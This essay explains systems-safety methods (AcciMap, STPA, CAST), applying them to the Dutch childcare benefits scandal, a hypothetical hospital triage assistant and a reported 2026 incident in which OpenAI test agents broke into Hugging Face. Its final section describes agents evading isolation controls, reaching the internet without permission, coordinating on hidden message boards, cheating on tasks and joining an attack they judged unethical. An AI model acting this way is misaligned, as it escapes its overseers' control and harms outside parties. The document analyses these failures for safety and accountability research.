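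In 2013, the tax authority received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recouped the sum every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive to seize money whether or not the accusations were correct. Pressure from management to meet the target plausibly influenced caseworkers' decisions, but this is harder to establish than the model's influence on them. An analyst could test it by comparing their decisions before and after the target came in.

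The "all or nothing" rule did not follow directly from the law. In 2009, the tax authority asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could reclaim everything when parents hadn't paid their own contribution. He recommended judging each case individually and saw room for partial repayment, but called the strict reading "arguable". The tax authority chose it, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, let it stand.

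The tax authority had created the practice of full recovery, and the Council of State's approval gave it a reason to continue, and then to apply the rule to administrative errors as well. In late 2012, the state secretary for Finance wanted parents in one case to pay only the contributions they owed. After another ruling from the Council of State, his officials cited the court in telling him that full recovery was now the only legal option, and he gave way.

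The Ministry of Social Affairs was responsible for childcare benefit policy, while the tax authority, which administered the benefit, belonged to the Ministry of Finance. In late 2014, tax officials proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, which would have been €300 in the invented example. Officials at Social Affairs did not favour the change. The next state secretary for Finance offered to raise it with the Social Affairs minister but did not pursue it, and the existing rule remained until 2019.

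The ecosystem extends up to parliament and the cabinet. In 2004, the Council of State's advisory department recommended a hardship clause, which would have let the tax authority depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, essentially because it thought exceptions would disrupt a process handling so many payments. Parliament considered adding the clause but passed the law without it. In 2013, news broke that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to claim housing and healthcare benefits. Ministers demanded tougher action on benefit fraud in general, and the tax authority drew up its savings target that summer.

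An objection should have stopped a caseworker's mistake from becoming a family's debt. But the tax authority handled objections slowly and not independently of the official who had made the first decision, and parents often could not find out what they were accused of doing wrong. Parents who went to court faced the same judges who had accepted the "all or nothing" rule.

The map should also include a second route to the same loss. In 2013, the tax authority set up a team to pursue the organisers of large-scale fraud. When the team suspected a childcare agency, it could stop the benefits of all the parents who used that agency. Managers discussed an "80% wrong/20% correct" split among these parents but had no figures to support it. In the case the Ombudsman investigated, officials continued even after concluding that there was no evidence of fraud at the agency.

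These parents came under suspicion because of their agency rather than a risk score, so switching off the model would not have protected them. An analyst who included only what was connected to the model could have left them out. AcciMap helps because it starts from the loss. However, its arrows don't show how strong each influence was or what information came back up. A control structure is meant to show the latter.

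### Where to stop

A sceptic could object that this map can be extended indefinitely. Parliament passed the benefits law in a hurry partly because the government was introducing a new healthcare system, so health reform becomes a cause of a family's childcare debt. The health reform can then be traced to an election, and the election to voters. If everything is a cause, the analysis gives no guidance on what to repair, and everyone involved can blame someone else. This objection is especially strong here because the 2020 committee found that nobody had taken responsibility for the whole.

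The ecosystem's boundary has no natural stopping point, but this is true of any causal explanation. In root-cause analysis, investigators must also decide when to stop asking why, and stopping at the model is one such choice. This is a good reason to state the stopping rule openly. A practical rule is to include a factor if changing it would alter the path to the loss and some identifiable actor could change it.

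The "all or nothing" rule easily meets the conditions for inclusion. The cabinet replaced it with proportionate repayment in December 2019 and could have done so years earlier. Health reform fails the first condition, because no one knows whether parliament would have added a hardship clause if it had had more time. The clause itself is also a weaker candidate than it looks, because it would only have allowed leniency, and the tax authority had chosen the strict reading when its own lawyer offered a milder one.

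The "hardened political and social climate" that the House of Representatives describes meets the first condition but not the second, since no one is in charge of it. This is useful because it makes the analyst look instead for decisions that people could have made differently. She can replace the climate with the 2010 coalition agreement, which toughened the policy on fraud, and the 2013 requirement that extra checks pay for themselves.

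The Bulgarian gang exposes a gap in the rule. Its members were identifiable actors who could have chosen not to commit fraud, but advising fraudsters does not help a tax authority, which has to plan for their existence. The second condition should therefore also require that the actor be someone the analysis could reasonably advise. The rule then resembles Dobbe's advice to draw the boundary around what designers can influence, except that it also covers ministers, judges and members of parliament.

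Whether the model's use of nationality belongs to the ecosystem depends on which loss is being analyzed. If the loss is discrimination, removing nationality directly changes the path to it. If the loss is wrongful debt, the effect is less clear. If the tax authority had enough staff to check 1,000 families a month (another invented figure), the model would still have sent it 1,000 families without the nationality factor, with fewer foreigners among them. The foreigners no longer selected would have been better off and there would have been less discrimination, but the number of families ruined over a signature might have stayed much the same.

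### A doubtful case

The rule's result is less certain when the harm follows from how a company makes its money. Terren's example is recommender systems, the software that chooses what social media users see next. He describes them as technically sound tools for increasing engagement, and attributes the polarisation and misinformation they amplify to the platforms' incentive to pursue attention whatever the consequences.

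It is hard to say whether changing the business model would alter the path to the loss. A platform that charged subscriptions instead of selling advertisements would still have an incentive to keep people coming back, and users would still pass on false stories. "Polarisation" is also too vague a loss to trace, because it doesn't happen at a particular moment or to a particular person.

The second condition is also hard to apply. A platform's directors have the legal power to give up advertising, but they could lose money to rivals that kept it, and their shareholders might replace them. The business model belongs inside the boundary if "could change it" means having the legal power to do so, but it may fall outside if the phrase means being able to change it and stay in business. Legal power is the better reading, because otherwise any sufficiently profitable hazard would be left out of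 the analysis. This reading also includes legislators, who can impose the same limits on every platform at once.

Terren is less convincing when he says that the harm isn't in the algorithm's logic. Engineers make engagement the model's objective, much as the developers of the health-care algorithm designed it to predict costs. They could give the model another objective, such as how users rate a video a week later, if their managers allowed it. The model's objective and the company's incentive both belong on the map, with an arrow from the incentive to the objective.

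An analyst can make the case easier to analyze by choosing a narrower loss. Suppose a user watches one false video about a vaccine, and the platform shows her twenty more over the next week. The company's engineers could rerun that week's recommendations with a different objective and count how many of the twenty remain.

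## Analysing control and feedback step by step

The control structure, which adds the feedback that an AcciMap leaves out, comes from Leveson's accident model, STAMP.

In STAMP, a *controller* is a person, organisation or program that acts on something, called the *controlled process*, to keep it within safe limits. The controller uses *control actions*, such as an order, a dose or a software update, and learns about the results from *feedback*. It chooses each action using its *process model*, the information it holds about the process, which may be out of date or wrong. This is different from a trained model. A nurse's process model is what she believes about her patients and equipment, while a thermostat's is the last temperature it recorded.

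### Accidents in which nothing breaks

If that picture is wrong, an accident can happen even though every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander this way in the *STPA Handbook*. The spacecraft slowed its descent with engines, which its software had to shut down as soon as the spacecraft landed. Sensitive sensors on the legs signalled contact with the ground, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal behaviour, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

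A critic could reasonably call the missing requirement a software defect, but the software would still have passed verification against its written requirements.

People's pictures of a system can be wrong in the same way. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that made an unusually soft landing in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, did not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy and raised the engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

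### Losses and hazards

STPA is a method for anticipating such accidents. Analysts name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and write scenarios that explain how each could happen. They then derive constraints from the scenarios. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to programs that learn by trial and reward, counts this as a fifth step.

In this invented example, a hospital's emergency department uses an AI triage assistant. A nurse enters each arriving patient's complaint, age, pulse, temperature and blood pressure. The model suggests an urgency level from 1 (treat immediately) to 5 (can wait for hours). The nurse then sets the level, which determines the patient's place in the queue.

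The hospital wants to prevent two losses:

- **L1**: a patient dies or suffers lasting injury because treatment came too late.
- **L2**: patients from one group wait longer than equally ill patients from another.

The analysts identify three hazards that could lead to them:

- **H1**: a seriously ill patient is waiting at a level that is not urgent enough (L1, L2).
- **H2**: so many patients have an urgent level that the department can't treat them all promptly (L1).
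- **H3**: equally ill patients have different levels depending on their group (L2).

STPA analysts assume the worst conditions outside the system. A wrong level may do no harm on a quiet morning, when a doctor can see a level 4 patient within ten minutes, but the same patient may wait five hours on a Saturday night. H1 therefore counts as a hazard at both times.

### The control structure

The analysts next record who controls what, and what each controller finds out.

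| Controller | Acts on | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Vendor | Approves the assistant, sets conditions, can order its withdrawal | Incident reports, notices of significant changes |
| Vendor | Model | Trains it, tests it, installs new versions | Test results, customers' complaints |
| Hospital management | Nurses | Sets rules for using the assistant, staffing and training | Average waiting times, patients' complaints |
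| Nurse | Patient's place in the queue | Sets the level, checks on waiting patients | Measurements, the patient's appearance, the suggested level |

The model also belongs in the first column if the hospital's rules require nurses to follow its suggestion. It then controls the nurses and belongs above them on the map. If they are free to ignore the suggestion, it is just feedback. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) makes the same distinction for an alert for blood infections in premature babies, with one diagram for doctors who may use the alert and another for doctors who must.

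The table already shows a gap in feedback. Nurses sometimes skip the blood pressure reading on busy nights, and neither management nor the vendor learns how often.

### An update the hospital doesn't hear about

The nurses know from experience that the assistant suggests level 2 as a precaution when a reading is missing. Skipping a reading may therefore move a healthier patient up the queue, but it rarely endangers that patient.

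Other hospitals complain that too many patients get urgent levels. The vendor retrains the model and changes it to estimate a missing reading from the other measurements. In the vendor's tests, which use complete records, the new version is more accurate than the old one. The vendor classifies the update as minor and installs it overnight without telling the hospital.

Suppose that a fifth of the hospital's seriously ill patients have a reading missing. With complete records, the old version rated 4% of seriously ill patients too low, and the new one rates 3% too low. With a reading missing, the old version rated none too low, and the new one rates 12% too low. The overall shares are:

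Old version: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 0% = 3.2%

New version: 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 12% = 4.8%

The number of seriously ill patients rated too low rises from 32 to 48 per 1,000, although the vendor's tests show a fall from 40 to 30.

The model is doing what the vendor specified, and the nurses are working as they did the week before. Management even sees average waiting times fall, because fewer patients with minor complaints get level 2. But the nurses' understanding of the assistant is now wrong. According to Rismani and colleagues, a controller needs a goal, the power to act, current information about the process, and an understanding of how the process works. The nurse still has her goal and the power to set the level, but she no longer understands how the assistant treats a missing reading, and her screen doesn't show that it has estimated one. The 737 MAX pilots discussed by Kroll and colleagues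 had a similar problem with Boeing's new subsystem.

### Four ways for an action to be unsafe

Analysts consider four ways that each control action could lead to a hazard. The table applies them to the nurse and the vendor.

| Type | Nurse | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Does not set an urgent level for a seriously ill patient whose blood pressure is missing (H1) | Does not correct a known tendency to underrate one group (H1, H3) |
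| Given when harmful | Sets an urgent level for a minor complaint when the department is full (H2) | Installs a version that treats missing readings differently while nurses rely on the old treatment (H1) |
| Wrongly timed or ordered | Sets the level before taking the readings (H1) | Installs a version before the hospital has trained its nurses (H1) |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Stops checking on a patient who is still waiting (H1) | Stops monitoring a new version after one quiet week (H1) |

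The fourth type applies only to actions that continue for some time, such as checking on patients or monitoring a new version. Setting a level is a single act, so a nurse cannot stop it too soon.

A full description of an unsafe action names the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. Without the context, "the vendor installs a new version" describes something that is usually safe, and a rule against it would stop the vendor from correcting faults. The action becomes unsafe when the new version treats missing readings differently and the nurses don't know.

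### From scenarios to constraints

Analysts then write *loss scenarios*, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe action. The vendor might install the update without warning because it believes that hospitals enter complete records. Its test data were complete, and no hospital had reported missing entries. The regulator requires notice only of significant changes, and the vendor decides which ones qualify. The nurse might accept level 4 for a seriously ill patient because she believes the assistant would have suggested level 2 if the missing reading mattered.

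In some scenarios, a correct action has no effect. For example, the nurse might raise a patient to level 2 while the doctors' screen still sorts the queue by the model's suggestion. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly because new practitioners may get stuck building them and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

The quickest way to derive a constraint is to turn a hazard into its opposite, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does. H1 becomes "no seriously ill patient may wait at a level that is not urgent enough". This is the right goal, but it doesn't specify what the vendor or the nurse should do differently. The scenarios lead to more specific constraints, and each needs an owner.

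| Constraint | Owner |
|---|---|
| The vendor installs no new version until the hospital has accepted a written description of what will change | Vendor's head of releases |
| Before accepting a version, the hospital tries it on its own past records, including incomplete ones, and tells nurses what will change | Chief nurse |
| The assistant suggests no level until the nurse has entered every reading, though she can always set one herself | Vendor's head of design |
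| Nurses repeat the readings of waiting patients every hour | Senior nurse on the shift |
| The vendor reports any change in the treatment of missing readings as significant | Regulator's head of medical devices |

The constraint on missing readings is the most dependable because it works even if nobody reads the vendor's description. But it may slow nurses down on busy nights, so the hospital should test it before relying on it. The hourly readings depend on staffing. A senior nurse with two colleagues and sixty waiting patients can't provide them, so management has to be responsible for the staffing level.

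Constraints can also create hazards. Suppose the vendor discovers that the model underrates heart attacks in women. If the vendor has to wait two weeks for the hospital to accept a correction, the correction is an action not given when needed. The hospital could let the vendor install urgent corrections immediately, as long as it phones the senior nurse first.

Supplying missing feedback is sometimes enough to prevent a failure. According to Leveson and Thomas, pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator. The simulator didn't reproduce the slight dip of the nose that pilots feel as a real aircraft stops, so they braked harder and longer than necessary. Adding the dip was a better repair than buying stronger pedals or retraining the pilots.

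### Using the same map after an accident

CAST is the counterpart of STPA for accidents that have already happened. Suppose the hospital has none of these constraints. A man arrives on a Saturday night with a fever and seems confused. The nurse doesn't measure his blood pressure, the new version suggests level 4, and she accepts it. He waits four hours and dies of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

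According to MIT-(IC)3's *Cyber Safety* (2015), a set of slides on applying CAST to a data breach, investigators usually stop when they find a human error. An inquiry could easily end with the nurse who skipped the reading. In CAST, analysts go through every controller on the map and establish what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had, and why its action seemed reasonable at the time.

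The nurse believed the assistant was cautious about missing readings, which had been true until the update. Management had seen waiting times fall and had no figures on missing readings. The vendor had tested the new version on complete records and found an improvement. The regulator had let the vendor decide which changes to report. The analysts then look at the whole structure and find that it had no channel for telling nurses about a change in the assistant.

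Hindsight makes such explanations hard to accept. After the death, it is obvious that the nurse should have measured the man's blood pressure, but she may have skipped the reading a hundred times before without harm. Kroll and colleagues say that investigators should generally assume people acted in good faith on the information they had. Analysts should drop that assumption if the evidence contradicts it. If the assistant's log shows that the nurse invented a reading, for example, they have to say so.

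CAST analysts can use logs and interviews to find out how control failed, while STPA analysts have to imagine how it might fail. CAST analysts can also check the hospital's earlier STPA, if it has one. If that analysis included this scenario, they need to explain why its constraint didn't work. If it didn't, they should look for other scenarios that it missed for the same reason.

### PHASE

Engineers developed STPA for aircraft, power plants and similar systems. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied it to three real systems to find out what has to change for AI. The first, a sepsis alert for premature babies under development in the Netherlands, uses a simple statistical formula and leaves the decision to a doctor. The second, under development in a Canadian research project, is a program that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient and sets the dose without human approval. The third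 case was image generators, which some filmmakers use to sketch scenes for clients.

The team found that STPA's main concepts and steps applied to all three but needed some changes. It published the changes as a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

PHASE widens the idea of a loss beyond death, injury and damage to include poor performance and social harms, such as lost privacy or creativity. It also draws boundaries around activities, such as preparing data or using the product. Developers control which data they use and how they design a model, but have much less control over what it learns. A component in PHASE's control structure can be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another, as with the sepsis alert.

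Identifying unsafe control actions required the least change, although whether an action was unsafe often depended on its social setting. The loss scenarios include a new group in which retraining, updates or new uses change a system's abilities faster than its safeguards change. The hospital's unannounced update is an example.

Ordinary software also changes after release, although the team presents this group as unique to AI. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, had already extended STPA to systems that alter their own behaviour while running. They classify changes by when engineers can show them to be safe. The classes range from changes that don't affect any safety function to changes that nobody can show to be safe in advance, so someone has to assess them while the system is running.

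PHASE's case studies found problems well outside the models. For the image generators, they identified 22 potential unsafe control actions in preparing the training data alone. One team decided which images to filter out, while another built the product. If the filtering team had too many reviews to finish on time, the product team could go ahead with outdated filters. A test of the finished model might show that harmful images had got through, but not that the cause was an overloaded review team.

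When the analysts in the insulin study looked only at the device, they found 17 unsafe actions. Most would give the patient too much or too little insulin, and none were directly related to social or ethical risks. When they looked at how developers design the program, they found that a narrow training environment could leave out underrepresented groups and lead to ineffective doses for them.

These studies show that people can apply the method to AI, but not that it prevents harm. The sepsis alert was running in the background without influencing doctors, and the insulin program was still at the research stage, so nobody could check which of the predicted hazards would occur in use. None of the three systems was an agent. The lead author carried out the analyses, with contributions or feedback from experts and co-authors. Someone with other values might have named different losses, and the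 team recommends that several people do the analysis and compare results. It also acknowledges that diagrams of control and feedback leave out much of how people work together.

### Applications to the most capable models

Researchers have since applied STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) extends the lander's lesson to AI, arguing that each AI might operate exactly as trained and still lead to hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also covers situations where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. One of its constraints is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy.

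A developer can meet this constraint only if it knows what the model can do. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that the results of model evaluations inform the process models used in STPA. If evaluators let a model work on a task for an hour but a customer lets it work for a week, the evaluation may lead the developer to underestimate the model and choose safeguards that are too weak.

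The same paper suggests using STPA to decide where companies need capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. For example, if an unsafe action is possible only once a model can find security flaws on its own, that ability is a natural place for a threshold. The paper calls for more research on the value of STPA so that developers can weigh it against the cost.

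### Whether developers would use it

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer introduced STPA in about five minutes, using a new surgical technique as the example, and then discussed it with the participant for ten minutes. One interview left out STPA for lack of time.

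Many participants liked starting with the people affected and what they could lose. Some also found the four types of unsafe action useful. But they doubted that their companies would adopt the method, because product teams get credit for launches, and work on risk delays launches. One product manager said the companies might need "to hire an entirely new type of person". Participants also wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would explore it.

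The interviewees were giving first impressions of an unfamiliar method, and none had expertise in safety engineering. They also had too little time to comment properly on loss scenarios, which are probably the hardest part of STPA. The interviews are therefore better evidence about obstacles to adopting STPA than about how well it works.

### Objections to the method

**Harms such as unfairness have no agreed definition of safe.** Everyone agrees that a crashed aircraft is a loss, but people disagree about what counts as unfair. Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 older patients, 200 of them seriously ill, and 1,000 younger patients, 50 of them seriously ill. In both groups, the model marks 90% of the seriously ill patients and 10% of the others as urgent.

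| | Seriously ill, rated urgent | Others, rated urgent | Share of urgent ratings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Younger patients | 45 | 95 | 32% |

This is fair by the hospital's definition of L2, because equally ill patients have the same chance of an urgent rating whatever their age. Someone who thinks an urgent rating should be equally reliable for everyone could call it unfair. No imperfect model can fully meet both standards when the two age groups have different rates of serious illness.

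STPA can't settle this disagreement, but it requires analysts to write down which loss they mean before they start. According to the PHASE paper, this makes an omission visible and open to challenge. A patients' group could read L2 and object to it, but might never find out about a choice hidden in the model's code. It still matters who takes part, because nobody else can object until the hospital publishes its list.

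The interview study notes that STPA cannot show whether a technology is good for society, and gives the example of software that classifies people by gender. An analysis could make such software slightly safer, but would not settle whether anyone should automate that task at all. A hospital should likewise decide whether it wants a triage assistant before using STPA to improve one.

Models are probabilistic, so the actions of a model that is right 97% of the time are hard to classify as safe or unsafe. STPA requires analysts to decide only whether an action could be unsafe, not to estimate how often it will be. Leveson and Thomas think this is an advantage over older methods that multiply failure probabilities, because software and people don't fail at random as worn-out valves do.

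The objection does affect how analysts should write constraints. "The assistant must never underrate a seriously ill patient" is impossible to meet, since the new version underrates 3% of them even with complete records. An owner can guarantee that the assistant won't suggest a level while a reading is missing. The hospital can also set a limit, for example by suspending the assistant if it underrates more than 4% of seriously ill patients in a monthly sample.

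Leaving out probabilities also makes it harder to decide which of the 22 unsafe control actions to address first. One researcher in the interviews said that a concern can be serious even when nobody knows whether it is 10% or 90% likely. The hospital can at least measure some frequencies itself. If a fifth of its seriously ill patients are missing a reading, that problem should be fixed before one that arises twice a year.

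**The method takes a lot of time and skill.** The PHASE study's lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three image-generator analyses. This apparently excludes gathering the information, which involved eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA has cost much less than older methods in comparisons, but they developed it. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2024), Thomas says that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient.

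For a product that could delay treatment for thousands of patients, a week of an analyst's time is a small expense. Training is harder to arrange, especially for a small hospital. PHASE suggests starting with a simple diagram of three or four controllers and processes connected by four or five control actions. A nurse, a manager and someone from the vendor could draw one in an afternoon and might well discover the missing readings while doing so.

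They would also have to keep the analysis up to date, because the vendor's next update could make it wrong, but they would only need to revise the parts the update affects. For example, an update that changes how the assistant treats missing readings affects the entries for the vendor and the nurses, but not the regulator's powers. Hospitals that use the same assistant could share most of the work, although each would have to find out how often its own nurses skip a reading.

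## Missed warnings and responsibility in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The nurses in the hospital example relied on an outdated understanding of the assistant because nobody had told them about the update. Accidents also happen in organisations after someone has noticed a problem. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the break-in.

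### Drift and the normalisation of deviance

Rasmussen's idea of drift towards danger describes what people do. Kroll and colleagues connect this drift with neglected maintenance and with procedures that staff stop following because they seem unnecessary. *Normalization of deviance*, a term from sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, describes what people regard as acceptable. When an organisation sees a fault and no visible harm follows, it comes to treat the fault as normal.

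The two often go together, because once people accept one step, they judge the next step against it. But drift can also happen while the people doing the work object. If a hospital cuts one night nurse every year and the remaining nurses protest each time, the ward becomes less safe even though nobody on it thinks the staffing is normal.

Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. According to Kroll and colleagues, a few engineers had repeatedly warned that launching in temperatures colder than the rockets were designed for would raise the risk of failure. Pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch. Vaughan argues that social and organisational conditions had obscured the danger, so an abnormal state of the equipment had come to seem acceptable. Without that explanation, the launch could look like a single bad decision in which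 managers overruled good advice.

A one-off bad decision breaks an organisation's usual standard, whereas under normalisation the decision meets a standard that has slipped. Replacing the managers might prevent another one-off bad decision, but their successors would inherit the slipped standard. An investigator therefore has to find out how the organisation handled earlier warnings as well as the last one.

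### Six things to look for

Kroll and colleagues draw six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters. They can serve as a checklist for an investigator:

- *Poor risk perception*: did people underestimate the danger, perhaps because each of them knew only part of it?
- *Incentives*: did the organisation reward people for growth or speed at the expense of safety?
- *Permanent rush*: did it save time by cutting safety work? The US Navy did this when it shortened an overhaul of the submarine Scorpion, which was later lost.
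- *No bad news*: did unwelcome information get lost or altered on its way up? After a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, its risk staff changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, the bank collapsed after rates rose.
- *Safe components, unsafe system*: did anyone infer that the whole was safe from tests of its parts?
- *Kick the can*: did designers or managers leave the hard decisions, and the blame, to operators?

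A yes to any of these questions identifies a possible contributing factor. The investigator still has to show that it affected what happened.

### What OpenAI saw and decided

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved in the break-in used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

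OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, which gives the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn of the board |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
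| 5–6 July | After an internal service crashed, responders found that an intruder had taken administrator control of it | Rebuilt the service, blocked the known flaw and withdrew the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | No new warning in OpenAI's account | Resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Nothing that OpenAI connected with a break-in | The tests continued while agents broke into Hugging Face |
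| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual account activity, then evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Stopped ExploitGym and informed Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | One more version of the model, after OpenAI believed it had shut them all down | Reported the shutdown on 23 July, stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July, and shut down the last version on 29 July |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

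Other accounts differ from this one in ways that affect how the staff's decisions look. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a "64-day sequence of operational failures", which is the time from 26 May to the last shutdown on 29 July. The break-in began about 46 days after the first warning, which OpenAI dates only to around 26 May.

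They also date about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to 27 June. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the outside review that produced those counts, dates the activity to 8–13 July. The on-call staff therefore did not approve the huge operation that the later figures describe.

OpenAI's explanation for its July decision also leaves a question open. The company says its leaders did not know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication when they dealt with the compromised service. But its responders had found the board on 27 June, eight days earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, includes the May sighting but leaves out the advice of 27 June. A reader of the summary could conclude that only a distant team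 had known about the board, although staff handling a security alert had also known.

The repair of 5–6 July also left part of the problem in place, because responders reconnected the service to a research model that had probably learned to look for ways around such restrictions. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and it believes that this training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and built another board.

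### What the checklist finds

There is good evidence of poor risk perception. One team had a warning in May and the on-call staff had another in June, but the leaders had neither in front of them in July, when they saw an attack on a service and repaired the service. If they had seen all three warnings together, they might also have asked why agents kept finding ways to communicate.

The lesson that accidents can happen even when every component works applies only partly here, because the service had real security flaws. But the alarm worked on 27 June, and the responders traced it to the right test. The next failure was the decision about how to respond, which a more sensitive alarm would not have fixed.

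The other lessons have weaker support. OpenAI resumed the tests two days after discovering that an intruder had controlled one of its services. That suggests haste, but OpenAI has not published its reasons for the restart. It reports that its later pause in training caused significant cost and delay, but this doesn't establish that anyone kept the tests running to avoid either.

News of the May sighting did not reach the leaders, but information can get lost without anyone suppressing it. Nguyen and colleagues find it telling that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. The firings would be strong evidence of a culture that punishes bad news if those alarms were the reason for them, but the firings alone don't establish that.

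Whoever was on call put off the problem by advising that a highly capable model be allowed to continue. OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that the earlier arrangements were unclear.

Staff saw forbidden behaviour more than once and the work went on. This could be normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to a deviation they know about. But the three groups may have known little of what the others had seen, so each may have been meeting the problem for the first time. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. It is unclear whether those researchers knew this at the time or learned it from the investigation.

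The messages staff exchanged on 27 June could help settle the question. If someone wrote that agents do this all the time, that would be good evidence of normalisation. If someone wrote that the behaviour was alarming but nobody on shift had the authority to stop a run, the problem was in the control structure. If staff had a clear rule for such cases and overlooked it, the failure was closer to a single bad decision.

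### Three readings of the incident

OpenAI attributes the break-in to model behaviour, missing safeguards and a weak response to early signs. It names four patterns in the models: cheating to earn a high score, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

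This reading explains well why the agents started looking for ways to cheat. A model that OpenAI had trained to persist faced tasks that may have had no solution, and giving up earned no reward. Training had also made matters worse, since OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems sometimes earned a reward during one of the model's training runs and became more common as the run went on.

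It explains less well why people let the tests continue. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". But its staff had already seen the message board twice, and the test's creators had said that some of the tasks might be impossible, so neither factor was unexpected in July.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had already used knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June staff had an alert but let the run continue.

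OpenAI's new response rule addresses that problem. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Kroll and colleagues recommend this kind of commitment, in which an organisation agrees beforehand that a concern will be decisive instead of arguing about it each time. The responders on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have called it a false alarm, but the rule would have stopped the run only if OpenAI had classed network scanning as severe enough.

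Nguyen and colleagues think that calling agents "rogue" or "misaligned" distracts from the company's conduct. Their essay introduces a Princeton report on *AI model hazards*, which they define as "conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards" for which companies can be held accountable. On this reading, OpenAI's managers set the agents' goals, chose the safeguards, received the warnings and restarted the tests. Investigators who begin with the model's behaviour may help the company avoid responsibility for those decisions.

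This account best explains what happened between late May and 7 July, because no fact about the model explains why a warning failed to reach the people who needed it. It also fits the evidence on safeguards. In a test OpenAI devised afterwards, the models' tendency to attack computer systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

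The operational reading is less able to explain what the agents did once they found one another. Wijk and colleagues found that of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, although agents recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. OpenAI quotes one agent that decided it should not harm real systems, paused, and then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some other agents refused to take part. All of them lacked the same safeguards, so this lack cannot explain why some refused and others joined.

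Nguyen and colleagues can correctly reply that OpenAI chose the training that produced this behaviour, which matters for accountability. But nobody decided that a model trained to cooperate with approved partners should also cooperate with strangers on a message board. Calling the failure conventional doesn't explain how that happened, which engineers need to know to prevent a repetition.

They also write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI did stop them once it shut down the runs and the model. However, it had tried to restore control on 5 and 6 July while keeping the tests available, and agents got round the new restrictions by 8 July. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI could switch the agents off, but it is much weaker for the claim that OpenAI could keep them within bounds while they worked.

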